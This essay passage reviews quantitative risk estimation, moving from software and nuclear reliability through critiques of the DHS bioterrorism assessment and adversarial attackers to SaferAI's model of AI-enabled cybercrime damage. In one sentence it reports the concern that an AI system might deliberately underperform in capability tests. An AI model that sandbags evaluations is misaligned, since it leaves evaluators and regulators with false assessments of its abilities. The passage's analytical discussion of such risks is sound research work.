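| 1 in 100 per flight | 300 flights | More than twice as many as the Shuttle made |
| 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 60,000 reactor-years | 600 years for 100 reactors |
| 1 in 100,000 per flight | 300,000 flights | About 820 years at one flight a day |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours | About 340,000 years for one machine |

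The last row is the usual target in civil aviation for failures that would destroy an airliner. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, researchers at NASA, concluded that testing flight-control software to show statistically that it meets this target would take far too long. Tracking how quickly the software improves as programmers fix its faults would not help, because that method also needs an impractical amount of testing at such low failure rates.

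Decomposition could get round this problem if the parts were known to fail independently. If separate teams write three versions of a program and each version fails once in 10,000 hours, multiplication puts the chance of all three failing in the same hour at one in a trillion. But experiments had shown that separate programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that no practical experiment could establish independence at the level required. Ruling out shared failures at a rate of one in a billion hours would require running the versions together for billions of hours, which the multiplication was meant to avoid.

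Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with Bayes' theorem. If someone starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). It therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of running for another ten is 99%, but the test provides very little evidence about the next billion. Someone can be more confident only by starting with strong confidence in the system, and the conclusion then depends much more on that confidence than on the test.

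A very low failure rate can still be real. Airliners have come close to such rates, and large fleets eventually accumulate enough flying hours to show it, but only after the decision to let people fly. The 3/n rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout, so a major redesign or a new version of the software puts part of the earlier record in doubt.

### What nuclear power had

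Rasmussen's team had years of records for pumps, valves and pipes, many of them from other industries that used the same parts in similar ways. Even so, the estimates for pipe failures spanned several orders of magnitude. Reactor designs also changed slowly enough for experience to accumulate, and an operator in 1985 still had much the same plant as in 1975. The team expected the reactors of the year 2000 to be different and safer, however, and warned readers not to apply its estimated core-melt rate to them.

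The industry could also act on what it learned. In one of its two reactors, the team found that the largest source of melt risk was a problem with check valves, which had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. After Three Mile Island, engineers redesigned control rooms so that operators could see what was happening. These improvements made the original estimate out of date, but each new analysis started from better data and a longer list of known accidents.

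Even with all these advantages, the estimate was too low by a factor of four to ten on most ways of counting, and this became clear only after three accidents over more than 30 years. A new technology may have no failure rates for its parts, and its makers may replace it before it has built up a record. Developers already replace AI models within months. An analyst who puts an uncertainty of a factor of five on an estimate for such a system is claiming the precision that the Lewis review refused to accept for reactors.

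## Attackers who respond to the defence

A terrorist, unlike a reactor pump, can observe defences, gather information and choose another target, method or day in response. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) nevertheless applied the reactor engineers' method to bioterrorism. Outside reviewers rejected the result, and risk analysts spent the next few years arguing over whether the method can handle such an opponent, known as an adaptive attacker.

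### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years to guide spending on biodefence. DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academies, to review the first assessment. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support, and raised more basic doubts about how DHS had represented terrorists' behaviour.

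DHS's analysts had drawn an event tree with 17 stages, from how often a group would start an attack to whether anyone would detect it. One stage was the choice among 28 biological agents. According to *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, such a tree has up to 1,003,290,624 paths. Many paths stopped early, for example because the authorities caught the group. The largest tree for a single agent contained 192,928 scenarios, and another contained only 1,184. A typical scenario had a probability of about one in 10 billion and could kill tens of thousands of people.

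In five of the 17 stages, the authorities could intercept or detect the attack. The other 12 were decisions by the attackers, but the analysts assigned them probabilities too, as if they were random events. The probabilities came from experts, most of whom worked for Battelle, the contractor that carried out the assessment.

The choice of agent alone required 896 probabilities, one for each agent in each of 32 situations. The operations researcher Washburn (2008) questioned the analysts' shortcut in *Review of BTRA Modeling*. The analysts asked the experts for a single figure per agent, based on terrorists' known preferences, and used those figures to fill in all 896 probabilities. They also adjusted the figures with formulas to account for how deadly each agent was, so deadliness would have counted twice if the experts had already considered it.

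The experts also gave a range for each probability, and a computer drew 500 versions of each tree from these ranges. The committee showed that this step was unnecessary. Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a branch lies between 10% and 50%, with an average of 30%. If the experts' uncertainties about different branches are independent, the overall distribution of deaths is the same as if the expert had said 30%.

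One mistake was in the formula for groups that attack repeatedly. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group continues until one fails, the expected number of successful attacks after a first success, including that one, is 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 this is 10. DHS's formula gave 1.25, and the contractor's attempted correction gave 91. Even the right formula assumes that the probabilities stay the same after an attack. Judging by how the United States behaved after September 2001, the committee thought that any detected attack would change every probability in the tree.

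DHS published only relative risks. The analysts divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28 agents, so the shares added up to 1, and their report did not give the total. The committee imagined the country introducing cheap alarms and effective quarantine, and cutting the expected deaths from every agent to a third. Each agent's share would stay the same, so none of the published results would change.

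In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a National Academies committee concluded that nobody should base decisions on DHS's assessment until the department had corrected it. The rankings were probably skewed, and nobody could tell by how much. The committee's main objection was that the analysts had asked experts to predict what terrorists would choose. In a problem this complex, it argued, analysts should derive the probability of each choice from an analysis of the attackers' aims and options. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, all members of the committee, add in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the verdict was unanimous and that DHS's 2008 update would not have changed it.

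Parnell and colleagues also argue that if the same method had been applied before the September 2001 attacks, it would have multiplied several small probabilities and made the risk of those attacks look insignificant. This argument is weaker. If terrorists have 1,000 plausible combinations of target and weapon, the correct probability for each may be about 0.1% even when some attack is certain. A low figure for the combination they chose would not show that the method had failed, as long as the total was right.

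DHS (2008) rejected most of the criticism in a reply to a draft of the review. It acknowledged one mathematical error but said the error had not affected the results. It also said that it had explained how it calculated the relative risks, that White House officials had found them useful, and that the calculation could be removed with the "push of a button". DHS had described the division, but readers could not reverse it without knowing the total. DHS also pointed out that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that a simpler method run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the details of the tree. It is less reassuring about the attackers, because both methods could have relied on the same mistaken assumptions about them.

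DHS's best argument was that intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so the probabilities already reflected an intelligent attacker's choices. An expert can allow for how terrorists would respond to today's defences, but the probability then stays fixed in the tree. The committee noted that if scientists discovered that an agent was much more effective than they had thought, the probability of attackers choosing it would stay the same in the tree.

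### Rankings that defeat or fulfil themselves

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, took the objection further. Brown had sat on the committee. Their target was a formula that DHS and many terrorism researchers used:

risk = P(attack) × P(success given attack) × consequences.

Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker will choose the third, because the defender will have prepared for the top two and the bottom two probably wouldn't work. Whatever order the experts choose, the attacker will avoid the attacks they rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong.

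Another attacker has no idea which attack would work and so chooses the one the experts rank as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then always right, and it would be just as accurate if the experts had drawn it up at random. The experts might have produced the same ranking for both attackers from the same evidence, and they could not have learned from that evidence which attacker they faced.

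The middle term of the formula, the chance of success given an attack, has a similar problem. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. An attacker who insists on at least 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who insists on at least 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The defences are the same in both cases. An expert who estimates the chance of success is therefore also guessing how patient the attacker is, perhaps without realising it.

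### Two possible attacks

A defender could avoid some of these problems by keeping the assessment secret. Brown and Cox's main example shows that secrecy isn't enough, because attackers can learn about the target for themselves.

An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can guard heavily against one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or guard lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and does not care how many people die.

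On these figures, the attacker should choose B, so an analyst would give B a probability of 1 and devote the whole defence to it. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. The attacker then uses B if it would work, which has a 60% chance, and otherwise tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With no defence, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 1 million + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 million, or 720,000.

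Guarding B heavily saves 900,000 lives whenever the attacker uses B, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Guarding both lightly saves 800,000 lives whenever either attack succeeds, so it saves 0.72 × 800,000 = 576,000 on average. The defender who relied on the original probabilities would therefore choose the worse defence, although both probabilities were correct.

The attacker might also be able to research both attacks, or neither. The expected deaths in each case follow from the same figures. (If both attacks would work, the attacker is assumed to choose A.)

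| Defence | Attacker can research neither | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light on both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the attacker can research neither attack, the probability of attack A is 0 and that of attack B is 1. If the attacker can research only B, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, and if the attacker can research both, they are 0.3 and 0.42. The defender cannot tell which pair is correct because they don't know what the attacker can research. Brown and Cox call such a collection an uncertainty set, meaning all the probabilities consistent with what is known. They recommend the defence with the least bad worst case, which here is guarding both lightly. But if the attacker turns out to be unable to research either attack, 60,000 more people die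 on average than if the defender had guarded B.

Research matters only if it can change the attacker's choice. If it could only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%, B would remain the better choice whatever the attacker found, and the original analysis would be right.

When the attacker can research both attacks, an attack is less likely but a successful attack is more likely. There is a 28% chance that the attacker finds that neither would work and does not attack, which is why Brown and Cox also conclude that the defender is safest in this case. But the attacks that do take place always succeed, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker knows nothing. With the best defence in each case, expected deaths are 144,000 against an informed attacker and 60,000 against an uninformed one.

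Past data can mislead a defender in the same way. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of more than 2,000 attacks but does not know that elite members carried out some of them and ordinary members the rest.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
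| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees that A succeeds four times as often as B overall and strengthens the defences against A. But B is about twice as likely to succeed for either kind of attacker. A looks more dangerous only because the elite members mostly used it. If all of them now switched to B and its success rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%.

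The example is a little contrived, because elite attackers who knew how well B worked would need some reason to have used A almost every time. That reason might be that A does more damage, in which case driving them to B might still save lives. Even so, the defender could not tell from the bottom row alone what would happen when the attackers switched to B.

### The case for conditional probabilities

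Ezell and von Winterfeldt defended PRA in a note that DHS (2008) attached to its reply. They repeated the case in a 2010 article with three other researchers, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment at DHS. They argued that terrorism does not require a different kind of probability, because all probabilities are conditional on what the analyst knows. The probability of a terrorist attack depends on the current defences and the terrorists' motives and abilities, just as an engineer's failure rate for a pump depends on how well the operators maintain it. In their view, the analyst should estimate the risk under present conditions and update the estimate whenever the defences change.

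They gave the example of devices that protect airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. Such devices would probably deter some terrorists from using missiles, and von Winterfeldt had already used decision trees to account for this effect. They also argued that relative judgements are easier than absolute ones. It may be very hard to say how likely a group is to attack the United States with radioactive material in the next ten years, but many people would agree that such an attack is more likely than one with a nuclear bomb, which is much harder to carry out.

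The two researchers asked seven specialists in risk and decision analysis about using PRA and event trees for terrorism. Five agreed that they are useful, including Garrick, who had helped to define risk as a set of scenarios, and Paté-Cornell. The other two had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods. Not all seven knew the 2006 assessment, so they answered about the method in general. They could therefore support the method and still agree with the committee about how DHS had used it.

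The argument about conditional probabilities is sound but limited. In the two-attack example, an analyst can get the right answer by adding a branch for the attacker's research. An analyst who isn't sure whether the attacker can research B can put a probability on that too. If the attacker can otherwise research nothing, guarding both targets is better whenever the probability that the attacker can research B is above 62.5%. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, but object that DHS's formula leaves it out.

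When nobody has a good basis for such a probability, Ezell and von Winterfeldt would still ask the experts for one, while Brown and Cox would keep the whole uncertainty set. Neither approach gives a number that remains valid once people act on it, which is one test of a reliable risk number. If the analyst must produce new probabilities after every change in the defences, the old ones cannot show which change to make.

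Relative judgements of risk help less than they might seem to, because an attacker can respond to them by reading the defender's ranking and avoiding the top two places. Relative judgements also do not show how much a government should spend on countering terrorism overall.

Ezell and his colleague Collins answered Brown and Cox in a letter to the same journal, and Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011). Ezell and Collins, as quoted in the reply, called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider what terrorists know but analysts do not. Ezell and Collins also complained that "simple toy examples" did not prove that the alternatives would work on a realistic scale. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

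That is logically correct, but the 2010 article had called expected loss "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk, and a useful indicator can sometimes be wrong. Neither side had data on how often it misleads real defenders. The complaint about scale also deserves an answer, because a defender choosing between two attacks can list everything the attacker might know, whereas DHS had to consider 28 agents and 12 kinds of decision.

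They also argued about whether experts can predict attackers at all. Brown and Cox cited research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005 as evidence that experts' probabilities for political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. This claim was too sweeping, because the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock later helped run, did far better than chance. However, they were forecasting events much more common than bioterrorism.

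The letter pointed to a US military project for forecasting crises, whose own standard was 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted the project's evaluation, which found that simple models could come close to that standard by predicting that countries at war would stay at war and countries at peace would stay at peace. If 95 countries in 100 do not change from one month to the next, a model that always forecasts "no change" is right 95% of the time but never predicts a new war. A high score of this kind is weak evidence that a model can predict a new kind of attack.

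### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies committee proposed modelling attackers' choices as decisions instead of assigning them probabilities. A decision tree looks like an event tree, but at some branching points a player chooses the branch that best serves their aims. Other outcomes, such as whether equipment works or a guard notices something, still depend on chance. The analyst works backward from the end of the tree, finds the attacker's best choice at each point, and calculates the risk from the resulting path.

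A fuller version has three steps. The defender invests in protection, the attacker sees it and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage using the resources bought in the first step. The defender looks for the investment that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best option.

In the two-attack example, suppose the attacker cannot do research but can see the defences, and now wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender guards B heavily, B would kill 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 people on average and A would kill 0.3 × 1 million = 300,000, so the attacker switches to A. An analyst who had given B a probability of 1 would have predicted 60,000 deaths, a fifth of the true figure. If the defender guards both lightly, A would kill 60,000 on average and B 120,000, so the attacker chooses B. This is the lowest average death toll the defender can achieve with defences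 the attacker can see.

A secret defence could work better. An attacker who wrongly believed that both targets were undefended would choose B, and a hidden defence there would hold the expected deaths to 60,000. If the secret leaked, the expected deaths would be 300,000. The National Academies committee thought that large investments are too visible to hide, but that a government might conceal how well it could limit the damage after an attack. The committee saw little point in concealing this unless the information would change the attacker's choice.

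A defence can also fail at a place the defender does not control. In 1988 terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb in Malta, where security was minimal. Airline staff transferred the bag in Frankfurt and then in London, where it was loaded on to Pan Am Flight 103. Nobody inspected it at either airport because staff assumed this had been done in Malta. The committee used the case to argue that one airline's incentive to pay for security depends on what it expects other airlines to do. An analyst who estimated the risk at each airport separately would have missed this dependence.

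All these models require the analyst to specify what the attacker wants and knows. DHS objected that the committee assumed attackers always knew which choices would do the most harm, when the US government often could not predict this even after years of sophisticated modelling. A realistic model would need to include how much harm terrorists *think* each attack would do, and DHS had no such information. It added that terrorists' aims are complex and hard to reduce to a single quantity to maximise.

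The committee replied that it wanted a cautious estimate of how much harm terrorists could do against a given set of defences, not a prediction of what they would do. If attackers are less well informed than the model assumes, or want something other than the most deaths, the actual harm will be lower. The defender who guards both targets lightly can expect no more than 120,000 deaths from an attacker without private information, whichever attack they choose. But a government that planned for such upper limits everywhere would spend a lot of money defending against attacks that nobody was going to attempt.

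Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between asking experts for the attacker's choice and assuming that the attacker always finds the most harmful option. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's goals, resources and beliefs, and then works out the best choice for each combination. Suppose the defender in the original two-attack example thinks there is a 30% chance that the attacker can research neither attack, a 50% chance that the attacker can research B, and a 20% chance that the attacker can research both. The probability of attack A is then

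0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26.

The same sum for B gives 0.684, and there is a 5.6% chance of no attack. Guarding both lightly would lead to about 137,000 expected deaths, compared with 176,000 for guarding B heavily. The analysis now produces the attack probabilities, as the committee wanted. But they depend on the 30%, 50% and 20%, which are the defender's guesses about the attacker's mind and cannot be checked against a record of similar attackers. These guesses may be easier to discuss with an intelligence analyst than a bare probability of attack, and the defender can test whether changing them would change the decision.

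The National Academies committee that reported on nuclear risks in 2023 thought that adversarial risk analysis would suit cases with few actors whose goals and abilities are fairly well known, such as a North Korean threat against the United States, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists. The report describes one application of a similar model, which Kucik and Paté-Cornell published in 2012. They modelled the choices of the Philippine government and an insurgent group on the island of Mindanao, using information from the Philippine and US armies, simulated three years of moves by both sides, and compared the results with what had happened. Analysts can check a model against the record of a long conflict between two known opponents, but they have no such record for a first attack by an unknown group.

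### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

In a nuclear crisis each side is both attacker and defender, so an action that makes one side feel safer can increase the danger to both. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem in 1958, according to the National Academies. If each government thinks it would do better by striking first, and suspects that the other thinks the same, either may attack out of fear, although both would prefer peace. American missiles that could destroy Soviet ones might therefore make the United States less safe, because Soviet leaders would have more reason to fire first. A government that puts its forces on alert as a deterrent may also look as if it is preparing to strike. If it switches on extra, less reliable warning systems as well, it is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to get a false alarm.

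The chance that a false alarm leads to war depends on what the people who receive it already believe. In January 2018, officials in Hawaii mistakenly announced a missile attack. The US government did not overreact, because other sensors showed nothing, the officers quickly admitted the mistake, and nobody thought North Korea was likely to attack Hawaii. The 2023 committee asked readers to imagine the same mistake in North Korea, which has fewer sensors, where officers might be afraid to admit an error, and where an American attack might have seemed likely at the time. A risk estimate would therefore need a different probability for each country that a false alarm leads to a launch.

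Estimates of the overall risk of nuclear war are very rough. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, starts with two clearly wrong figures. A risk of 1% a day is too high, since the world would probably not survive the year, and a risk of one in a million a year is too low. He then moves both limits inward by factors of ten until neither is easy to dismiss, and ends with about 1% a year, to the nearest order of magnitude. He argues that even a range of two orders of magnitude can be useful to policy makers. For example, a risk of 0.1% to 10% a year means a 5% to 99.5% chance of nuclear war over fifty years. Even the low end is alarming, but the two ends would justify very different policies. The committee noted that nobody had tested the approach widely.

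History narrows the range only slightly. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for about 77 years without a nuclear war. By the 3/n rule for a record without failures, the yearly risk is probably below about 4%, but the same record would be unsurprising if the risk were 1% or 0.001%. The risk has also varied over time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union at between one in three and one in two. If he meant nuclear war, and was right, the crisis carried as much risk as several decades at Hellman's rate.

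Kennedy's decisions also affected the risk. The blockade of Cuba made war more likely in the short term, but the committee pointed out that leaving the missiles in place might have made it more likely later. A president choosing between the two would need both probabilities, and could test only the one for the option he chose.

Published estimates of nuclear terrorism differ even more. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, calculated a 29% chance of an attack within ten years, based on assumptions about how many groups would try, how often, and how likely they were to succeed at each step. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome. If a group had an even chance of overcoming each one, its attempt would have less than one chance in a million of succeeding. If it had one chance in three at each, its attempt would have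 about one chance in 3.5 billion. Bunn's figure covers all attempts over ten years and Mueller's figures cover a single attempt, but even at one chance in a million per attempt, terrorists would have to make more than 300,000 attempts in ten years for the chance of an attack to reach 29%.

Soares's warning about long chains of moderate probabilities applies to Mueller's calculation, which also ignores how the group's skill affects its chances at multiple steps. Bunn's shorter chain is less exposed to both problems, but its inputs can't be checked because there is no record of attempts. The two estimates would support very different budgets.

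The National Academies committee of 2023 therefore recommended quantitative methods mainly for narrower questions, especially about a country's own equipment. Its examples include whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended, how quickly the material in a weapon degrades, and how likely a detector at a border crossing is to detect a given level of radiation. Engineers can test a detector thousands of times and publish a detection rate with a known error. But that rate applies only to vehicles that drive past the detector, and a smuggler who knows where it is can take another road.

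## How AI risk models turn test results into estimates of harm

An AI developer can run a test thousands of times and publish the result, but a test score is not an estimate of harm. Most companies' safety frameworks name a dangerous capability, test whether a new system has it, and add safeguards if it does. They don't estimate how much damage the system would do, with or without the safeguards.

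In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published the most detailed attempt so far to estimate harm from AI test scores. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied it to cybercrime. For each kind of attack, the method estimates yearly damage in dollars at several levels of AI capability.

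### Six steps from a score to a sum of money

SaferAI begins by choosing scenarios. Its researchers sorted attacks by attacker, target and type, which can give 560 combinations. They dropped unrealistic ones and near-duplicates, favoured attacks that had been common, and kept nine. These range from invoice fraud by a lone amateur to espionage by a leading state.

The second step is to split each scenario into factors:

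yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

In a hypothetical case, 50 groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 in damage. Multiplying these four factors gives $2 million in damage a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The researchers break the chance of success down further, into as many as 14 steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They found that narrow questions are easier for experts, but an expert answering a broad question may allow for attack routes that the narrow ones leave out. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer narrow questions, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen.

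The researchers next estimated a baseline, the damage that attackers would do without useful AI. They based it on incident reports, police and industry statistics, and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario and warned the reviewer that some might be false. The reviewer objected to all three.

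This test was weaker than it sounds. The researchers had raised one probability from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, together multiplying the chance of success by 2.2. The reviewer called the first "probably a little high", suggested 60%, and said the second felt a little high too. A reviewer who had not been expecting errors might have accepted both. The researchers had also marked the evidence behind all three original figures as weak.

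The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers chose two of the more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks they reviewed. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither measures how well an AI system can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception.

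In the fifth step, experts estimate uplift, meaning how much a given level of AI capability would increase attackers' ability to do harm. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates. Each run picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. This preserves some links between factors, since an expert who thinks AI will attract many more attackers may also expect more of them to succeed.

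### The experts and their stand-ins

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, with ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had 50 estimates to make per round. Typically, the experts read a description of a benchmark task and estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a certain step with an AI system that could do that task but nothing harder. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. SaferAI's forum post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

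Nobody knows the true answers, so the researchers could not measure the experts' accuracy. Instead, they checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who know they are in a minority perhaps should. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts seem to have adjusted their ranges and others hardly did. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability.

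For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. They tested it on the ransomware scenario, for which they also had human answers. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and at most 15% away. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

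These differences compound when the figures are multiplied together. If the language model's figures for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the correct total would be about 37 times its estimate, even if its probabilities were accurate. In the full ransomware model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes estimated less uplift from a more capable AI system than from a less capable one, which makes no sense if the more capable system can do everything the other can.

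Murray and colleagues also report that when the language model estimated the same AI system's uplift from each of two similar benchmarks, its answers were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. In an earlier exercise, its estimates closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These results show that the model's estimates are consistent, but they could still all be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, are cautiously optimistic that language models have absorbed enough technical literature to stand in for experts, which would make risk estimates cheap enough to use widely. They too have the problem that nobody can observe the quantities being estimated.

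### What the models found

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur invoice fraud scenario. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could do every task in both benchmarks. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across all the scenarios.

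In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage *fell* when attackers used the AI of 2025. The language model's explanation was that unreliable tools would get in the attackers' way. But the researchers found another cause in how the simulation turns a range into an average. For quantities, the average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

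Suppose a baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 100, which gives an average of 24. If the language model raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the range to 8 to 20, the average falls by almost half, to 13, even though the best guess went up. The language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so at least part of the fall came from the arithmetic. The same effect may have lowered the estimates in the other seven scenarios too.

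The human panel's results were lopsided in the opposite direction. The average damage was higher than three quarters of the simulated values because a minority of very high values pulled it up. The simulation draws on one expert at a time, so those values could come largely from one or two people. If eight experts expected damage to double and the ninth expected it to rise a hundredfold, the average increase would be almost 13-fold, which none of them expected.

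Some findings depend less on the totals. In the ransomware scenario, the steps at which attackers were most likely to fail changed as AI improved, which could help defenders decide what to strengthen next. The estimates were also much more sensitive to BountyBench scores than to Cybench scores. SaferAI thinks this is partly because BountyBench's tasks are more realistic and experts can learn more from them about real attacks.

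### Which way the simplifications push the result

SaferAI is open about what the models leave out. Most of the omissions make the estimates too low, but two important ones make them too high.

| Simplification | Likely effect on estimated damage |
|---|---|
| No leak term for routes outside the model | Too low |
| Scenarios drawn mostly from past attacks | Too low in total |
| Ranges describe the average attack, not the worst ones | Too low |
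| More successful attacks do not attract more attackers | Too low |
| No uplift for steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time | Slightly too low |
| Benchmark scores taken at face value | Too low if AI systems underperform in tests |
| Defences stay the same | Too high |
| Attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards | Too high |

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity and do not claim to have included every route. They justify using familiar scenarios by arguing that wholly new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is reasonable for a one-year estimate, but less so if a regulator uses the model for longer.

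Leaving out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers matters because AI may raise both. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful to criminals, in which case 30 groups attack and 30% succeed, or of little use, in which case 10 groups attack and 10% succeed. Multiplying the average number of groups (20) by the average success rate (20%) gives four successful attacks. The correct average is five, because more groups attack when the success rate is higher. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time captures this link only to the extent that experts who expect more attackers also expect a higher success rate.

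The attack steps have a similar problem. Murray and colleagues asked for the chance of success at each step given success at the step before, and argue that for their purpose this is as good as conditioning on all the earlier steps. That is true if experts take success at one step to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they consider only the previous step, they will infer too little about the attacker's skill. In the earlier example of a five-step attack by someone equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, they would get 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or 22.6%, instead of the correct 29.5%.

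An AI system may score below its true ability in tests because the testers failed to elicit that ability or because the system deliberately held back. Such underperformance would affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included this possibility in the models, it would outweigh every other source of uncertainty.

SaferAI justifies the assumption of fixed defences by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. But defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, and companies that lose more money to attacks will spend more on security. The models also assume that criminals can get round any safeguards, and SaferAI thinks determined criminals mostly can. If only half of criminals could, the models would overstate the number of attackers with AI by a factor of two. Nobody knows whether these two assumptions raise the estimates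 of harm by more or less than all the omissions that lower them.

Data on actual harm could settle this, but little exists. Victims often keep attacks quiet, and attackers seldom report their failures. Even the total cost of cybercrime is uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 published estimates and warns that security companies have a commercial reason to inflate theirs. An inflated baseline makes the estimated damage in dollars too high, but it doesn't necessarily distort the estimated percentage increase from AI.

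SaferAI has not yet checked its models against real incidents, but some of their predictions are testable. One is that a certain kind of extortion will become much more frequent once AI systems can do all the tasks in BountyBench. SaferAI expects an increase large enough for security companies to notice. Even then, it would be hard to tell which AI systems had caused it, because their abilities and the attacks are changing at the same time. SaferAI also hopes to register predictions before controlled experiments that compare people's performance with and without AI.

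### Whether wide ranges permit confident claims

Other researchers had identified a problem with putting numbers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If an argument needs 20 independent claims and each is 95% certain, the whole argument is only 36% certain. Murray and colleagues accept that this problem partly applies to their own method. But they believe that ranges and simulation still allow them to make top-level claims with high confidence. They give the example of 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

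They are right that a broad claim does not need precise inputs, but confidence in it still depends on how the errors in those inputs are correlated, which nobody has measured. Suppose a model estimates harm at $10 billion, and each of its ten inputs could be wrong by a factor of two either way. If the errors are independent, the overall factor is nine, as in the earlier table of combined errors, and the range runs from $1.1 billion to $90 billion. A claim of more than $1 billion holds over that whole range. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overall factor is 171 and the low end drops to $58 million, so the claim no longer holds over the whole range.

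Confidence falls further because the model itself may be flawed, a possibility that Ord and colleagues raised about safety arguments. If there is a 25% chance that the model is badly wrong, and the claim would then have only a 50% chance of being true, 90% confidence falls to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80%. SaferAI's own results suggest that such doubts are serious. The human panel and the language model used the same factors, scenario and benchmarks, yet their estimates of the increase could differ by more than a factor of ten.

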